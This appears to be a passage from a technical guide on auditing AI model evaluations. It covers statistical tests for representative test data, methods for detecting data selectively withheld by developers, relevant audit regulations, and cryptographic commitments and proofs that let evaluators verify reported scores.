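The classifier test works on data without obvious columns, such as text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried it on papers from a machine-learning conference. The test distinguished papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning in all 500 trials, and it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials when both samples came from the same subject. The evaluator can also look at the records that the classifier sorted most confidently, which often show how the samples differ.

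Sometimes the difference a test detects is trivial. When the same researchers compared real photographs with computer-generated ones, their tests separated the two almost perfectly, however good the generated pictures looked, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in every image. Similarly, a test could separate two samples of loan data because their dates are formatted differently. An evaluator should therefore put both samples into the same format before testing, and find out what caused an alarm before accusing anyone.

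*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two drawbacks of classifier tests. The records used to train the classifier cannot also be used for testing, and accuracy is a coarse measure because each record is classified either correctly or incorrectly. Both drawbacks make the test weak on small samples.

### What a pass is worth

The Kullback–Leibler test missed a fault in the supplied set of 200 loans that it had detected in the set of 2,000. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) stresses that a sample may pass a two-sample test simply because the test lacks power. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power of the classifier test. If the two samples differ enough for a classifier to reach 53% accuracy, the test will detect the difference 85% of the time with 2,000 records set aside, but only 21% of the time with 200.

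Evaluators can estimate the power of any of these tests by simulation before they run it. An evaluator who worries that a supplied set has too few self-employed applicants could take a large body of reference data and make a copy with two-thirds of the self-employed removed. They would then draw one sample from the original and one from the copy, run the test, and repeat this a thousand times. The share of runs in which the test detects a difference is its estimated power against that fault. If it is 30%, a pass is only weak evidence that the supplied set has enough self-employed applicants.

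A better remedy is an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the two populations differ by at least some margin, and the evaluator accepts them as similar only if the data rule that out. A small sample then counts against the developer instead of in its favour.

Suppose 15% of the applicants are self-employed in both the supplied set and the reference sample, and the evaluator will tolerate a difference of up to five percentage points. The simplest equivalence test at the 5% level checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. With 200 records in each sample, the interval is ±5.9 points, so the evaluator cannot declare the shares equivalent even though they are identical in the two samples. With 2,000 records in each, the interval narrows to ±1.9 points and the evaluator can declare them equivalent.

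The margin of error allowed in a group's share of the sample should depend on how much that error would change the score. If the model is right about 90% of employees and 70% of self-employed people, an error of five percentage points in the self-employed share changes the overall accuracy by 0.05 × 20, or one percentage point. An evaluator who needs the accuracy to within one point can accept a five-point margin.

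Liu and Gandy extend the idea from single shares to whole distributions, using the MMD to measure the difference. They warn that a common shortcut for computing the threshold can lead auditors to conclude too often that different populations are equivalent when the margin is small. Their resampling method controls that error but needs more data to reach a conclusion. An MMD margin is also hard to choose, because an MMD of 0.1 does not readily translate into points of accuracy. For most audits, a list of important columns with a margin for each will be easier to defend.

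### Text, and what a comparison leaves out

Exam questions and chatbot prompts are text, so the evaluator first has to convert each one into numbers or categories. Length is a single number, which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare. Topic labels are categories, which suit the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MMD or a classifier can compare embeddings.

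Long lists can also make MMD less likely to detect a difference. Reddi and colleagues tested MMD on two bell-shaped distributions whose averages differed by a fixed amount in a single coordinate. As they added coordinates in which the distributions were identical, the test's power fell, whatever value of γ they chose. MMD could likewise miss a difference in difficulty that shows up in only a few of an embedding's thousand numbers. Evaluators can reduce each embedding to a few dozen numbers before testing, but that discards information.

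Rabanser and colleagues point out that any such reduction can hide a change in the inputs, because it gives many different inputs the same numbers. They thought this very unlikely unless someone was trying to cause it, and said that their methods were no defence against an adversary. In their experiments on images, the most successful approach was to run the images through an already trained classifier and compare its outputs. An evaluator with query access could similarly compare the model's answers on the supplied inputs with its answers on reference inputs, without needing to know the correct answers.

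Even a perfect match on inputs does not show how the model performs on them. A question about the boiling point of water at sea level and one about its boiling point on the summit of Everest have the same topic, similar lengths and probably similar embeddings, but the second is harder. Two sets of physics questions could therefore match on every measure of this kind and give very different scores. The answers can also differ. If the bank changed its definition of default in 2022, two identical applications from before and after the change may have different labels.

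The evaluator therefore needs to measure difficulty, for example by the share of other developers' models that answer each item correctly. If those models score 80% on the supplied set and 65% on the reference sample, the supplied set is easier, even if the texts look similar. Equal scores are less conclusive, because items chosen to suit the developer's model may not be easy for the others.

For an authority that holds the source pool and can query the model, the most direct test is to compare the model's score on the supplied items with its score on those left out. This test also has limited power. In the earlier example of 1,000 supplied items, the correlation of 0.05 raised the score by seven points, nearly five standard errors, which the test would detect. The correlation of 0.014, which was enough to overturn the verdict, raised the score by only 1.4 standard errors. About one random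 sample in six would be at least that far off, so the test could easily miss it.

### Whether the reference is sound

A two-sample test can show that the supplied data differ from a reference sample, but not which of the two is unrepresentative. Even if the test finds no difference, both may be unrepresentative in the same way. For example, census statistics about the adults in a lender's area are easy to obtain, but loan applicants are not a random selection of those adults, so a supplied set that matched the census perfectly might be a poor match for the lender's applicants. Records from a rival lender describe real applicants, but they may be different kinds of people from those who apply to the first lender.

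If the developer also supplied the reference data, a match is weak evidence that the test set is representative, because both may leave out the same difficult cases. Evaluators should find out who collected the reference data, when, and from whom, and which cases were lost or removed in the process. They can avoid most of these doubts by drawing the reference sample themselves.

### Reweighting to known shares

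When a test finds a mismatch in a column whose true shares the evaluator knows, they may be able to correct the score without new data. Each group receives a weight equal to its share of the target population divided by its share of the supplied set. The corrected score is then

Σ (group's share of the target population) × (model's score on that group)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 supplied loans went to self-employed people and the rest to employees, but self-employed people make up 20% of the bank's current applicants. The model correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 90% of the employees and 70% of the self-employed, so its raw accuracy is 89%. Reweighting the sample to match current applicants gives each self-employed borrower a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and each employee a weight of 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84, which lowers the accuracy to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

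The correction costs precision, because a fifth of the result now depends on 50 people. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here is about 680 instead of 1,000. The real loss is greater, because the model's results vary more among the self-employed. The standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, about what a random sample of 530 current applicants would give. If the supplied set had contained only five self-employed people, each would have had a weight of 40, the formula would give about 116 records, and one wrong prediction would move the accuracy by four points. With none at all, no weighting could help.

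Reweighting also assumes that the supplied members of each group are typical of that group. Rabanser and colleagues note that correcting for a difference between populations always requires some assumption, and that researchers usually choose between two. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the same input still leads to the same outcomes. The loan example relies on this assumption. Under label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, such as the share of borrowers who default, but borrowers with the same outcome still have the same mix of characteristics. The evaluator would then weight by outcome.

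Reweighting can correct the wrong mix of groups, but its assumption fails if somebody chose the cases within a group by their results. If the bank had left out every self-employed applicant on whom its model was wrong, the model would score 100% on the 50 self-employed applicants the bank supplied. Reweighting would then raise the estimated accuracy from 90.5% to 92%, making the error worse.

### Results against deliberate selection

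Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) concluded in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* that a dishonest developer can choose a sample that looks fair and is hard to recognise as biased, even for an observer with independent data from the same population. Lafargue and colleagues measured how much bias such a developer could hide when the authority holds the full dataset and runs several tests.

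They trained a neural network on each of their seven datasets and computed its true disparate impact ratio on the full file. The full file for Adult, a set of US census records on income, held only 5,000 people. They then produced samples that made the model look fairer than it was and tried to get them past seven tests. Six of the tests used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Wasserstein distance or MMD, each applied once to the full records and once to only the protected characteristic and the model's decision. The seventh was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the decisions. Each test had a false positive rate of 5%.

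The table gives the highest ratio in any sample that passed all seven tests.

| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| EMP (employment) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| INC (income) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MOB (mobility) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| PUC (public coverage) | 0.32 | 0.35 | None |
| TRA (travel time to work) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
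| BAF (bank account fraud) | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The tests did well on four of the datasets, Adult, EMP, MOB and PUC, where no sample that passed every test brought the ratio near the legal minimum of 0.8. On PUC, no 20% sample that passed every test improved the ratio at all. On the other three datasets, a model below the minimum could appear to meet it at both sample sizes. Two of those, INC and TRA, started not far below 0.8, so a small change was enough.

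BAF's ratio began at 0.35, and its weakness has a different cause. Only about 1% of the people in BAF have the outcome being measured, so a sample of 2,000 contains around 20 of them, and the ratio depends almost entirely on those 20. If the two groups were equal in size, even random samples would give ratios from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. An evaluator should therefore set the sample size by how many rare outcomes it will contain, rather than by the number of records.

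The number of records sampled also seems to matter more than the percentage. Adult and EMP both have a true ratio of 0.30, but a 10% sample is 500 people in Adult and 2,000 in EMP. The undetected gain was 0.24 in Adult and 0.07 in EMP. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the thresholds above.

These figures show what was possible rather than how often cheating would succeed, because the researchers drew up to 100 samples for each setting and needed only one to pass. Where a sample did pass, though, the median number of tries was four, so these results were not flukes. The researchers also assumed that the developer knew which tests the authority would run, and a developer without that knowledge would probably do worse. Better methods than the researchers used might improve a developer's chances.

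Running several tests helped, mainly because the tests fail in different ways. Some samples that were close to the file by Wasserstein distance failed the Kullback–Leibler tests every time. Adding tests that measure much the same thing helped less. Dropping both MMD tests hardly changed the results. The largest difference was on BAF, where the highest undetected ratio in a 20% sample rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

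They repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, with models that judged attractiveness and had true ratios of about 0.35. Comparing features computed by a neural network was more sensitive than comparing raw pixels, but with 10% samples, ratios of 0.95 or more still went undetected in 14 of the 18 combinations of features and methods they tried. With 20% samples, no undetected ratio reached 0.7. They suggest comparing embeddings for text but did not test this.

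Lafargue and colleagues recommend combining several tests and say that using a large sample is the most effective way to limit manipulation. In the bank's file, for example, the true ratio is 0.75, but about 6% of random samples of 2,000 loans would show 0.80 or more. No test of representativeness could justifiably reject those samples, because they are random, and a developer who could draw repeatedly would soon find one. With samples of 4,000 loans, the share falls to about 1%.

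They also advise auditors not to let the developer choose the sample freely, and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more samples. Seeing the full dataset would help more than any refinement of the tests, because the authority could then compute the 0.75 directly.

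## Checking for missing items and drawing the sample independently

A supervisory authority that asks the bank for its full file of 20,000 decisions still has to check whether any are missing. Financial auditors have the same problem with company accounts. They check separately whether a file is accurate, meaning that every record in it is genuine and correct, and whether it is complete, meaning that it contains every record that belongs in it.

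To check accuracy, the evaluator picks records from the file and traces each one to outside evidence, such as the letter that told the applicant the decision. To check completeness, the evaluator starts from the outside evidence and looks for the matching record in the file. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. An auditor who suspects that a company left sales out of its books could start from the shipping documents instead.

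Studying the supplied set alone does not show whether it is complete. Suppose one bank made 2,000 loan decisions and supplied them all, while another made 2,500 and deleted 500, leaving an identical file. Any calculation gives the same result for both files, so it cannot show which bank deleted records. Gaps in the record numbers may reveal a deletion, but an unbroken sequence is weak evidence of completeness unless someone outside the bank issued the numbers.

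### Looking for known cases

An evaluator may already know of some cases that belong in the pool. People the bank refused may have complained to an ombudsman, and court records may name others. If the product is a chatbot, the evaluator could talk to the public version before announcing the audit, keep copies of the conversations, and later look for them in the developer's logs.

Suppose the evaluator knows of k such cases, and the developer removed a share q of the pool without regard to which cases the evaluator knows. Each known case is still in the pool with probability 1 − q, so all of them are there with probability (1 − q)^k. The evaluator notices a removal if at least one is missing:

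chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With 30 known cases and 10% of the pool removed, this is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

| Share removed | 10 known cases | 30 known cases | 100 known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

If all 30 cases turn up, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that no more than 9.5% of the pool is missing. With that figure in the bounds on missing items, a model that scored 70% on the supplied items would have an accuracy of between about 63% and 73% on the whole pool. Finding all of 300 known cases would narrow the range to 69.3–70.3%.

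The check is also more likely to reveal deletions if the evaluator knows of cases the model got wrong. In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, deleting 143 of the model's 400 failures (36%) and none of its successes raised its score from 60% to 70%. An evaluator who knew of thirty successes would find them all present, while one who knew of just seven failures would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Complaints, successful appeals and press reports are good places to look for failures because they tend to concern decisions that went wrong. But such cases are not typical of the pool, so the share of them that is missing is a poor estimate of the share missing overall.

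A case may be missing because a clerk misspelt the name or the bank moved closed accounts to another system, so its absence does not prove that anyone deleted it. The evaluator should ask for the record and an explanation, then check whether the same explanation applies to other cases.

### Known cases the developer can guess

A developer who can guess which cases the evaluator knows can leave those in the pool. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for a closely related problem. In their setting the developer answers the evaluator's queries and may alter some of the answers, and the evaluator includes k queries whose true answers they already know. If q is the share of answers the developer alters, and r is the chance that the developer fails to recognise a known case, then

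chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − r × q)^k

The same reasoning applies if a developer removes cases instead of altering answers. With 30 known cases and 10% of the pool removed, the chance of detecting the removal is 96% if the developer recognises none of the known cases, 79% if they recognise half, and 45% if they recognise four in five.

The formula assumes that the developer recognises each case independently of the others, so it may overstate the evaluator's chance of noticing missing items. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the evaluator's list has leaked, and that the developer recognises every case if it has and none if it hasn't. The chance of noticing is then half of 96%, or 48%, instead of 79%. An evaluator can reduce this risk by collecting cases from several unrelated sources.

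The developer can also guess the cases more easily if it can see what the evaluator is doing. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to look for scam adverts in its public ad library, and removed the adverts that those searches would find.

Known cases also rarely reveal small changes. In an audit of 400 people split equally between two groups, altering two answers is enough to hide a one-point difference in approval rates. With five known cases and r = 0.8, the evaluator would notice the change about 2% of the time.

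Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audited cases inside a larger set. The developer and the evaluator might agree on 2,000 candidate cases. The developer runs the model on all of them and locks in the answers with a cryptographic code. The evaluator then reads 400 of the answers using private information retrieval, which fetches entries from a database without revealing to its owner which ones were fetched. The developer therefore cannot alter only the audited answers, and the evaluator learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of 400 cases.

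They calculated the benefit on three datasets, for a developer trying to hide half of the difference between two groups. On records of criminal defendants grouped by race, with 50 known cases, hiding the audit set raised the chance of noticing this from 68% to 90%. On social media posts grouped by language, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

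The improvement depends on an assumption made in all of these results, that the developer alters about enough answers to remove the whole difference, hoping to pass whichever cases the evaluator reads. A developer who removed only half of the difference across all the candidates would pass about half the time, and known cases would be no more likely to expose them than an ordinary audit.

### Comparing with a second source

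When the developer controls the only source of data, an auditor cannot tell from the data alone whether a set that meets the required standard was chosen honestly. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove a version of this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), for a platform that gives regulators a special interface for querying its model. If the platform knows the queries and the fairness measure, and can find answers that satisfy the measure, the regulator cannot distinguish those answers from a fair model's by inspecting them, however many queries it sends through that interface.

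The proposed remedy is to compare the regulators' interface with a source the platform has not tailored to the regulator, such as the public website. The two sources rarely match exactly. A recruitment website might show first names where the regulators' interface has a column for gender, so the evaluator has to guess gender from the name and will sometimes be wrong. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many mismatches an honest platform would produce, and raises an alarm only when there are clearly more.

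The same method can detect missing records. Suppose a credit bureau keeps a log of every applicant on whom the bank ran a credit check. The evaluator draws 200 names from the log and looks for them in the bank's file. In the past, 5% of such searches have failed for innocent reasons, such as a misspelt name or an abandoned application. An honest bank would therefore have about ten names missing. The evaluator flags the file if at least 16 are missing, which would happen to an honest bank less than 5% of the time. If the bank had removed 10% of its records at random, about 29 names would be missing and the evaluator would almost certainly flag the file. The chance would be about four in five if the bank had removed 5%, and about one in seven if it had removed 1%.

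Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested their version in a simulation using US census records, with a model that approved women at 24% of the rate for men. To reach the legal minimum of 80%, the simulated platform had to change about a third of the women's refusals into approvals. The evaluator guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. With a budget of 750 queries, the evaluator caught the platform 70% of the time by using 127 of them as cross-checks, and almost every time by using about 340. Each cross-check leaves one fewer query for measuring fairness, so the evaluator has to divide the budget between the two.

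The evaluator must estimate the rate of innocent mismatches from outside evidence, such as a census. If the developer supplies that estimate, the evaluator may mistake deliberate changes for ordinary matching errors. The second source must also be independent, because a website that recognised the evaluator and showed them special results would be no more reliable than the regulators' interface.

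### Keeping the evaluator's data private

Sometimes no second record of the model's decisions exists, but the evaluator has their own cases with correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses what an evaluator can detect with such cases. The evaluator gives them to the model and counts its errors. A platform that alters its answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes, so the evaluator raises an alarm when the error rate passes a threshold.

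This check works only if the platform does not know the evaluator's data and threshold. There is a proof that a platform that knows both can always choose answers that look fair and honest, if such answers exist. A public benchmark is therefore a poor choice for this check.

With private data, the evaluator can calculate before the audit starts how likely it is to catch a manipulated set of answers. That chance depends on how much the correct answers differ between groups, compared with the error rate the evaluator tolerates. If two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, a platform that equalises its predictions across them makes more errors. If the correct answers are equal across the groups, equalising the predictions need not add errors, and the method has no power to detect the manipulation. The calculation assumes that every model within the tolerated error rate is equally likely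 and that an honest platform never exceeds that rate, though in practice an honest platform with a poor model could.

More data does not always prevent the platform from cheating. Suppose the evaluator tolerates errors on 15% of cases and the model's unaltered answers are wrong on 12%. With 1,000 cases split equally between two groups, the platform can alter 30 answers without exceeding the threshold, which is enough to narrow the gap between the groups by six points. With 5,000 cases it can alter 150, which narrows the gap by the same amount. The experiments covered two tasks on photographs of celebrities and two models that predicted employment from census data, with between 100 and 5,000 audit cases. In three of these four settings, the platform could hide some unfairness at every sample size. The amount it could hide shrank to nothing only when the task was to tell whether the person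 in a photograph was smiling, which was easy enough for the evaluator to set a strict threshold.

Sending private cases to the model reveals the questions to its developer, though not the correct answers. Godinot and colleagues propose mixing these cases into a larger set, which would make it harder for the developer to pick them out.

### Facebook's missing users

In September 2021, academics learned that a dataset many of them had been using left out about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had supplied it through Social Science One, a research partnership, to let them study how people on the site interacted with links to news and misinformation. Alba (2021), in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, reported that the company had said the data covered all its users, but the US figures included only those who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings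 clear.

The error had gone unnoticed since February 2020, when Facebook shared the flawed version. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired Social Science One, as saying that dozens of papers had relied on the dataset. Its size, about 10 trillion cells, did not protect against the error. Researchers could not check it by looking up people they knew, because it counted views and clicks for each web address instead of listing users. If it had listed users and half were missing, looking up five known people would have given researchers a 97% chance of noticing.

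The gap came to light when Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the researchers' data with figures that Facebook had published on its most popular posts, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021). Engadget identifies those figures as a transparency report from August 2021. Facebook had prepared both sources, but for different purposes, and the omission affected only one of them.

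Facebook apologised and said that correcting the data would take weeks. Some researchers said they had lost months of work and that doctorates were at risk. One worried that the company was undermining the research on purpose. Cody Buntain, a member of the group, told reporters that researchers "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

The omission had made Facebook look worse, not better as suspected. In an addendum to their July 2021 study, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with the corrected data and found that fake news made up 7% of clicks, compared with 10% in the flawed version. Their main conclusion was still that the dataset exaggerated the share of fake news because it covered only links with at least 100 public shares, though by a factor of three instead of four.

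Their original paper had also contained a clue. Two estimates from an independent panel of internet users, filtered to imitate the dataset, were both 7%, compared with 10% in the dataset. At the time, other causes could have explained the difference, such as the panel's mix of phones and computers. When the missing users were restored, the figures matched. A disagreement between sources is therefore worth investigating even when it has a plausible innocent explanation.

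### What the rules let an evaluator demand

Financial auditors have the clearest duty to check for missing records. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence, says that an auditor who uses information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them. It ranks evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and adds that more of the same evidence cannot make up for poor quality. If two sources conflict, the auditor must do whatever further checks are needed to resolve the conflict.

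The current version also covers electronic records that the company received from others and passed on, such as purchase orders. The auditor must find out where the records came from and how the company handled them, then either test whether the company changed them or test its controls. This requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows an auditor to skip the separate testing after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that the records were changed in a way that would make them unreliable.

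These standards bind auditors of company accounts, not AI evaluators. They have force because a listed company needs an audit opinion, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An AI evaluator can follow the same practice, but a developer may be free to publish without the evaluator.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets standards for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Annex VII gives an outside assessor, called a notified body, full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires it. If the assessor is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it can run its own. But this procedure is mainly for biometric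 systems. A bank would normally assess its own credit model, although public authorities that enforce the Act can demand the data.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone systems such as credit models from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

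Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary that identifies the source of the data. The auditor normally works from records of the software's past use. But the law gives the auditor no power to demand the full records, and does not require anyone to check that they are complete.

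Developers can also grant access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It may require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication. Evaluators with this access can more easily find out what a company left out of the test data it supplied, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access.

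### Letting the evaluator draw the sample

If the evaluator chooses the items at random, the developer cannot pick favourable ones. The developer first gives the evaluator a list containing only a reference number for each item in the pool. The evaluator checks that known cases are on the list and compares its length with totals from other sources, such as the number of applications the bank reported to its regulator. The evaluator then draws reference numbers at random, and the developer hands over the matching items.

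A small random sample can be more informative than a large one supplied by the developer. In the earlier example, a slight preference for correct answers made 1,000 supplied items about as informative as 44 random ones. An evaluator who drew 400 items at random would know the model's accuracy to within about five percentage points, and could calculate that margin without assuming anything about the developer's motives.

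The evaluator should check the list for missing items before drawing the sample. Under PCAOB's sampling standard, every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected, and an item missing from the list can't be. A random draw from an incomplete list gives an unbiased estimate for the list, but not for the whole pool. The developer must also fix the list and the items' contents before learning which numbers the evaluator has drawn. A cryptographic commitment can prove that it did so.

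If some groups or outcomes are rare, the evaluator can draw more heavily from them and reweight the results. In the bank fraud data, drawing 200 frauds and 1,800 other cases would give a much better estimate of how often a model catches fraud than a simple random sample of the same size, which would contain only about 20 frauds. This works only if the list marks which cases are frauds and the evaluator can check those marks.

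The developer may be unable to produce some of the items drawn. Under PCAOB's standard, auditors should check whether their conclusion would hold if all the unavailable items were wrong. Suppose the required accuracy is 85%, and the developer supplies 388 of 400 items, of which the model gets 357 (92%) right. Counting the 12 missing items as failures gives 89%, or about 86% after subtracting the margin of error, so the model still passes. If 40 items were missing and the model got 331 of the other 360 right, it would again score 92% on the supplied items, but counting the missing ones as failures would give 83%. The evaluator would then need other evidence about the missing items. Under the standard, auditors should also consider why the items are unavailable, and what that implies about fraud and the integrity of the company's staff.

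Developers' main objection is confidentiality. The pool may contain customers' financial or medical details, trade secrets, or test questions that would lose their value if they leaked. These concerns are often justified, but most apply equally to a sample the developer chooses. If the bank will release 2,000 decisions of its own choosing, releasing 2,000 random ones exposes no more people. The list of reference numbers reveals little beyond the size of the pool.

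Random selection does stop the developer from avoiding the most sensitive records. To address this, the evaluator can read the items on the developer's premises or through a secure remote connection and take away only the results, or a regulator with a legal right to the data can draw the sample. Where the law forbids any disclosure, the developer can name the protected category before the draw, and the evaluator can treat it like any other legitimate exclusion.

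A developer has a weaker case for withholding a list of reference numbers than for withholding the data itself, because the list need not contain any personal or technical information. If the developer still refuses, the evaluator can report the score on the supplied items and state that the developer chose them.

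## Committing to data before the results are known

An evaluator who draws items by reference number still relies on the developer to hand over the right contents. Suppose the evaluator draws 500 items from a pool of 10,000, and the model fails 100 of them. Once the developer knows which items were drawn, it could change the answer keys for those 100 or put easier questions under the same numbers. The evaluator would have no earlier copy to compare them with.

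A cryptographic commitment fixes the test items in advance without disclosing them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) defines a commitment as hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about its content, and binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to show different content. A developer can therefore use one to prove that a file did not depend on information that came out afterwards, such as the result of a random draw.

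### Hashes and Merkle trees

The simplest commitments use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces a code of 64 letters and digits. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, so publishing the code binds the developer to that file. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can hash it and check that the codes match.

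It does not always make it hiding. If an item records only a reference number and whether the bank approved the loan, a curious reader can hash both possibilities and see which one fits. The developer prevents this by adding a salt, a long random string, before hashing:

commitment = H(salt, content)

A reader who doesn't know the salt would have to try every possible salt with every possible answer, which is far too many combinations to test. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the content and the salt together.

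With a single hash of the whole pool, the developer would have to reveal all 10,000 items to prove anything about one of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a pool of four items, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each item with its own salt, then hashes the results in pairs:

a = H(salt A, A), b = H(salt B, B), c = H(salt C, C), d = H(salt D, D)

left = H(a, b), right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)

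The developer publishes only the root and the number of items. To open item C, they reveal C, its salt, and the two codes d and left. The evaluator hashes C with its salt to get c, combines c with d to get right, combines left with right, and compares the result with the published root. If C differs from the original by even one character, the two won't match. The evaluator learns nothing about A, B or D, whose salts remain secret. The calculation also depends on C's place in the tree, so the developer cannot pass off item A as item C.

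Doubling the pool adds only one code to each opening. A pool of 10,000 items needs 14, which is less than 500 bytes.

### The protocol from start to finish

A full protocol for the pool of 10,000 has five steps.

1. The developer and the evaluator publish the rules: how to run the model, how to score each answer, how many items to draw, and which future random number will decide the draw.
2. The developer publishes a salted hash of the model's weights and settings, and the root and size of the pool.
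3. The random number comes out, and a published formula turns it into 500 item numbers. The formula might hash the random number together with 1, then 2, and so on, take the remainder of each result after dividing by 10,000, and skip repeats.
4. The developer opens those 500 items, and the evaluator checks each one against the root.
5. The committed model answers the 500 items, and the evaluator scores the answers.

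Neither side may control the random number. It could be the winning numbers of a particular national lottery on a set future date. The rules must name the date, because otherwise the developer could wait for a favourable draw and get the best of several scores.

The two sides can also generate the number themselves. Each picks a large secret number and publishes a commitment to it, then both open their commitments and combine the numbers. If at least one side chose at random, neither could have predicted the result. The developer should open first, because whoever opens second learns the result before the other side and could refuse to continue. A public lottery is more convincing to outsiders, who might otherwise suspect the two sides of agreeing on a number in private.

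Suppose the model gets 400 of the 500 items right, or 80%. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool lies between about 76.5% and 83.5%, even though the developer has disclosed only one item in twenty.

The openings also test the tree itself, since a root is only a code and some of the entries behind it might be blank or impossible to open. If 100 of the 10,000 entries were defective in this way, the draw would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The evaluator should count any item the developer cannot open as a failure.

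If the 500 items are not confidential, the developer can publish the openings so that anyone can repeat the checks. Otherwise, outsiders can at least confirm that the 500 item numbers follow from the random number.

### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment only rules out later changes to the data, so the score can still be misleading. The pool may already have been incomplete when the developer committed to it, and discovering this takes known cases or a second source. The data may also describe last year's applicants rather than this year's, or contain wrong answer keys, and the model may have trained on all 10,000 items.

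A hash also doesn't show when it was made, so the developer has to lodge it with the evaluator or publish it somewhere they cannot alter it afterwards. If they lodged commitments to 20 different test sets in different places, they could later reveal only the most flattering one, and the calculation for the best of 20 random sets would apply again. The evaluator should therefore agree in advance on one place for the commitment and accept no commitment lodged elsewhere.

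The order of the steps determines what the commitment protects against.

| The developer must fix | Before | Otherwise the developer could |
|---|---|---|
| The pool and its answer keys | The random number comes out | Change the items in the draw |
| The model and its settings | Seeing the test items | Fit the model to them |
| The scoring rule and pass mark | Seeing the model's answers | Choose the rule that gives the best score |
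| The source of the random number | Its value is known | Choose a favourable draw |

The five-step protocol meets three of these conditions. It cannot meet the condition about the model when the developer supplies the pool, because the developer had all 10,000 items while building the model. Committing to the weights in step 2 stops the developer from tuning the model to the particular 500 items, but the developer could already have trained it on the whole pool.

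### Proving a score without revealing the model

In step 5, the evaluator has to know that the answers came from the committed model. If the developer gives them access to the weights, perhaps on a secure machine, they can hash the weights, check that the hash matches the published one, and run the model themselves, but few developers will allow this.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. An honest prover can always convince the checker of a true statement, and there is almost no chance that a dishonest prover could get a false one accepted. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for proofs that a reported score came from the declared test set, the committed model and the agreed scoring method.

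*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early general system that translates a model's calculation into a long list of arithmetic conditions. For each test item, the developer runs the model as usual and then generates a proof that weights with the published hash turn this input into this output. The evaluator checks the proofs and calculates the accuracy. A further proof can cover the accuracy alone, so that the individual answers stay private. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same weights.

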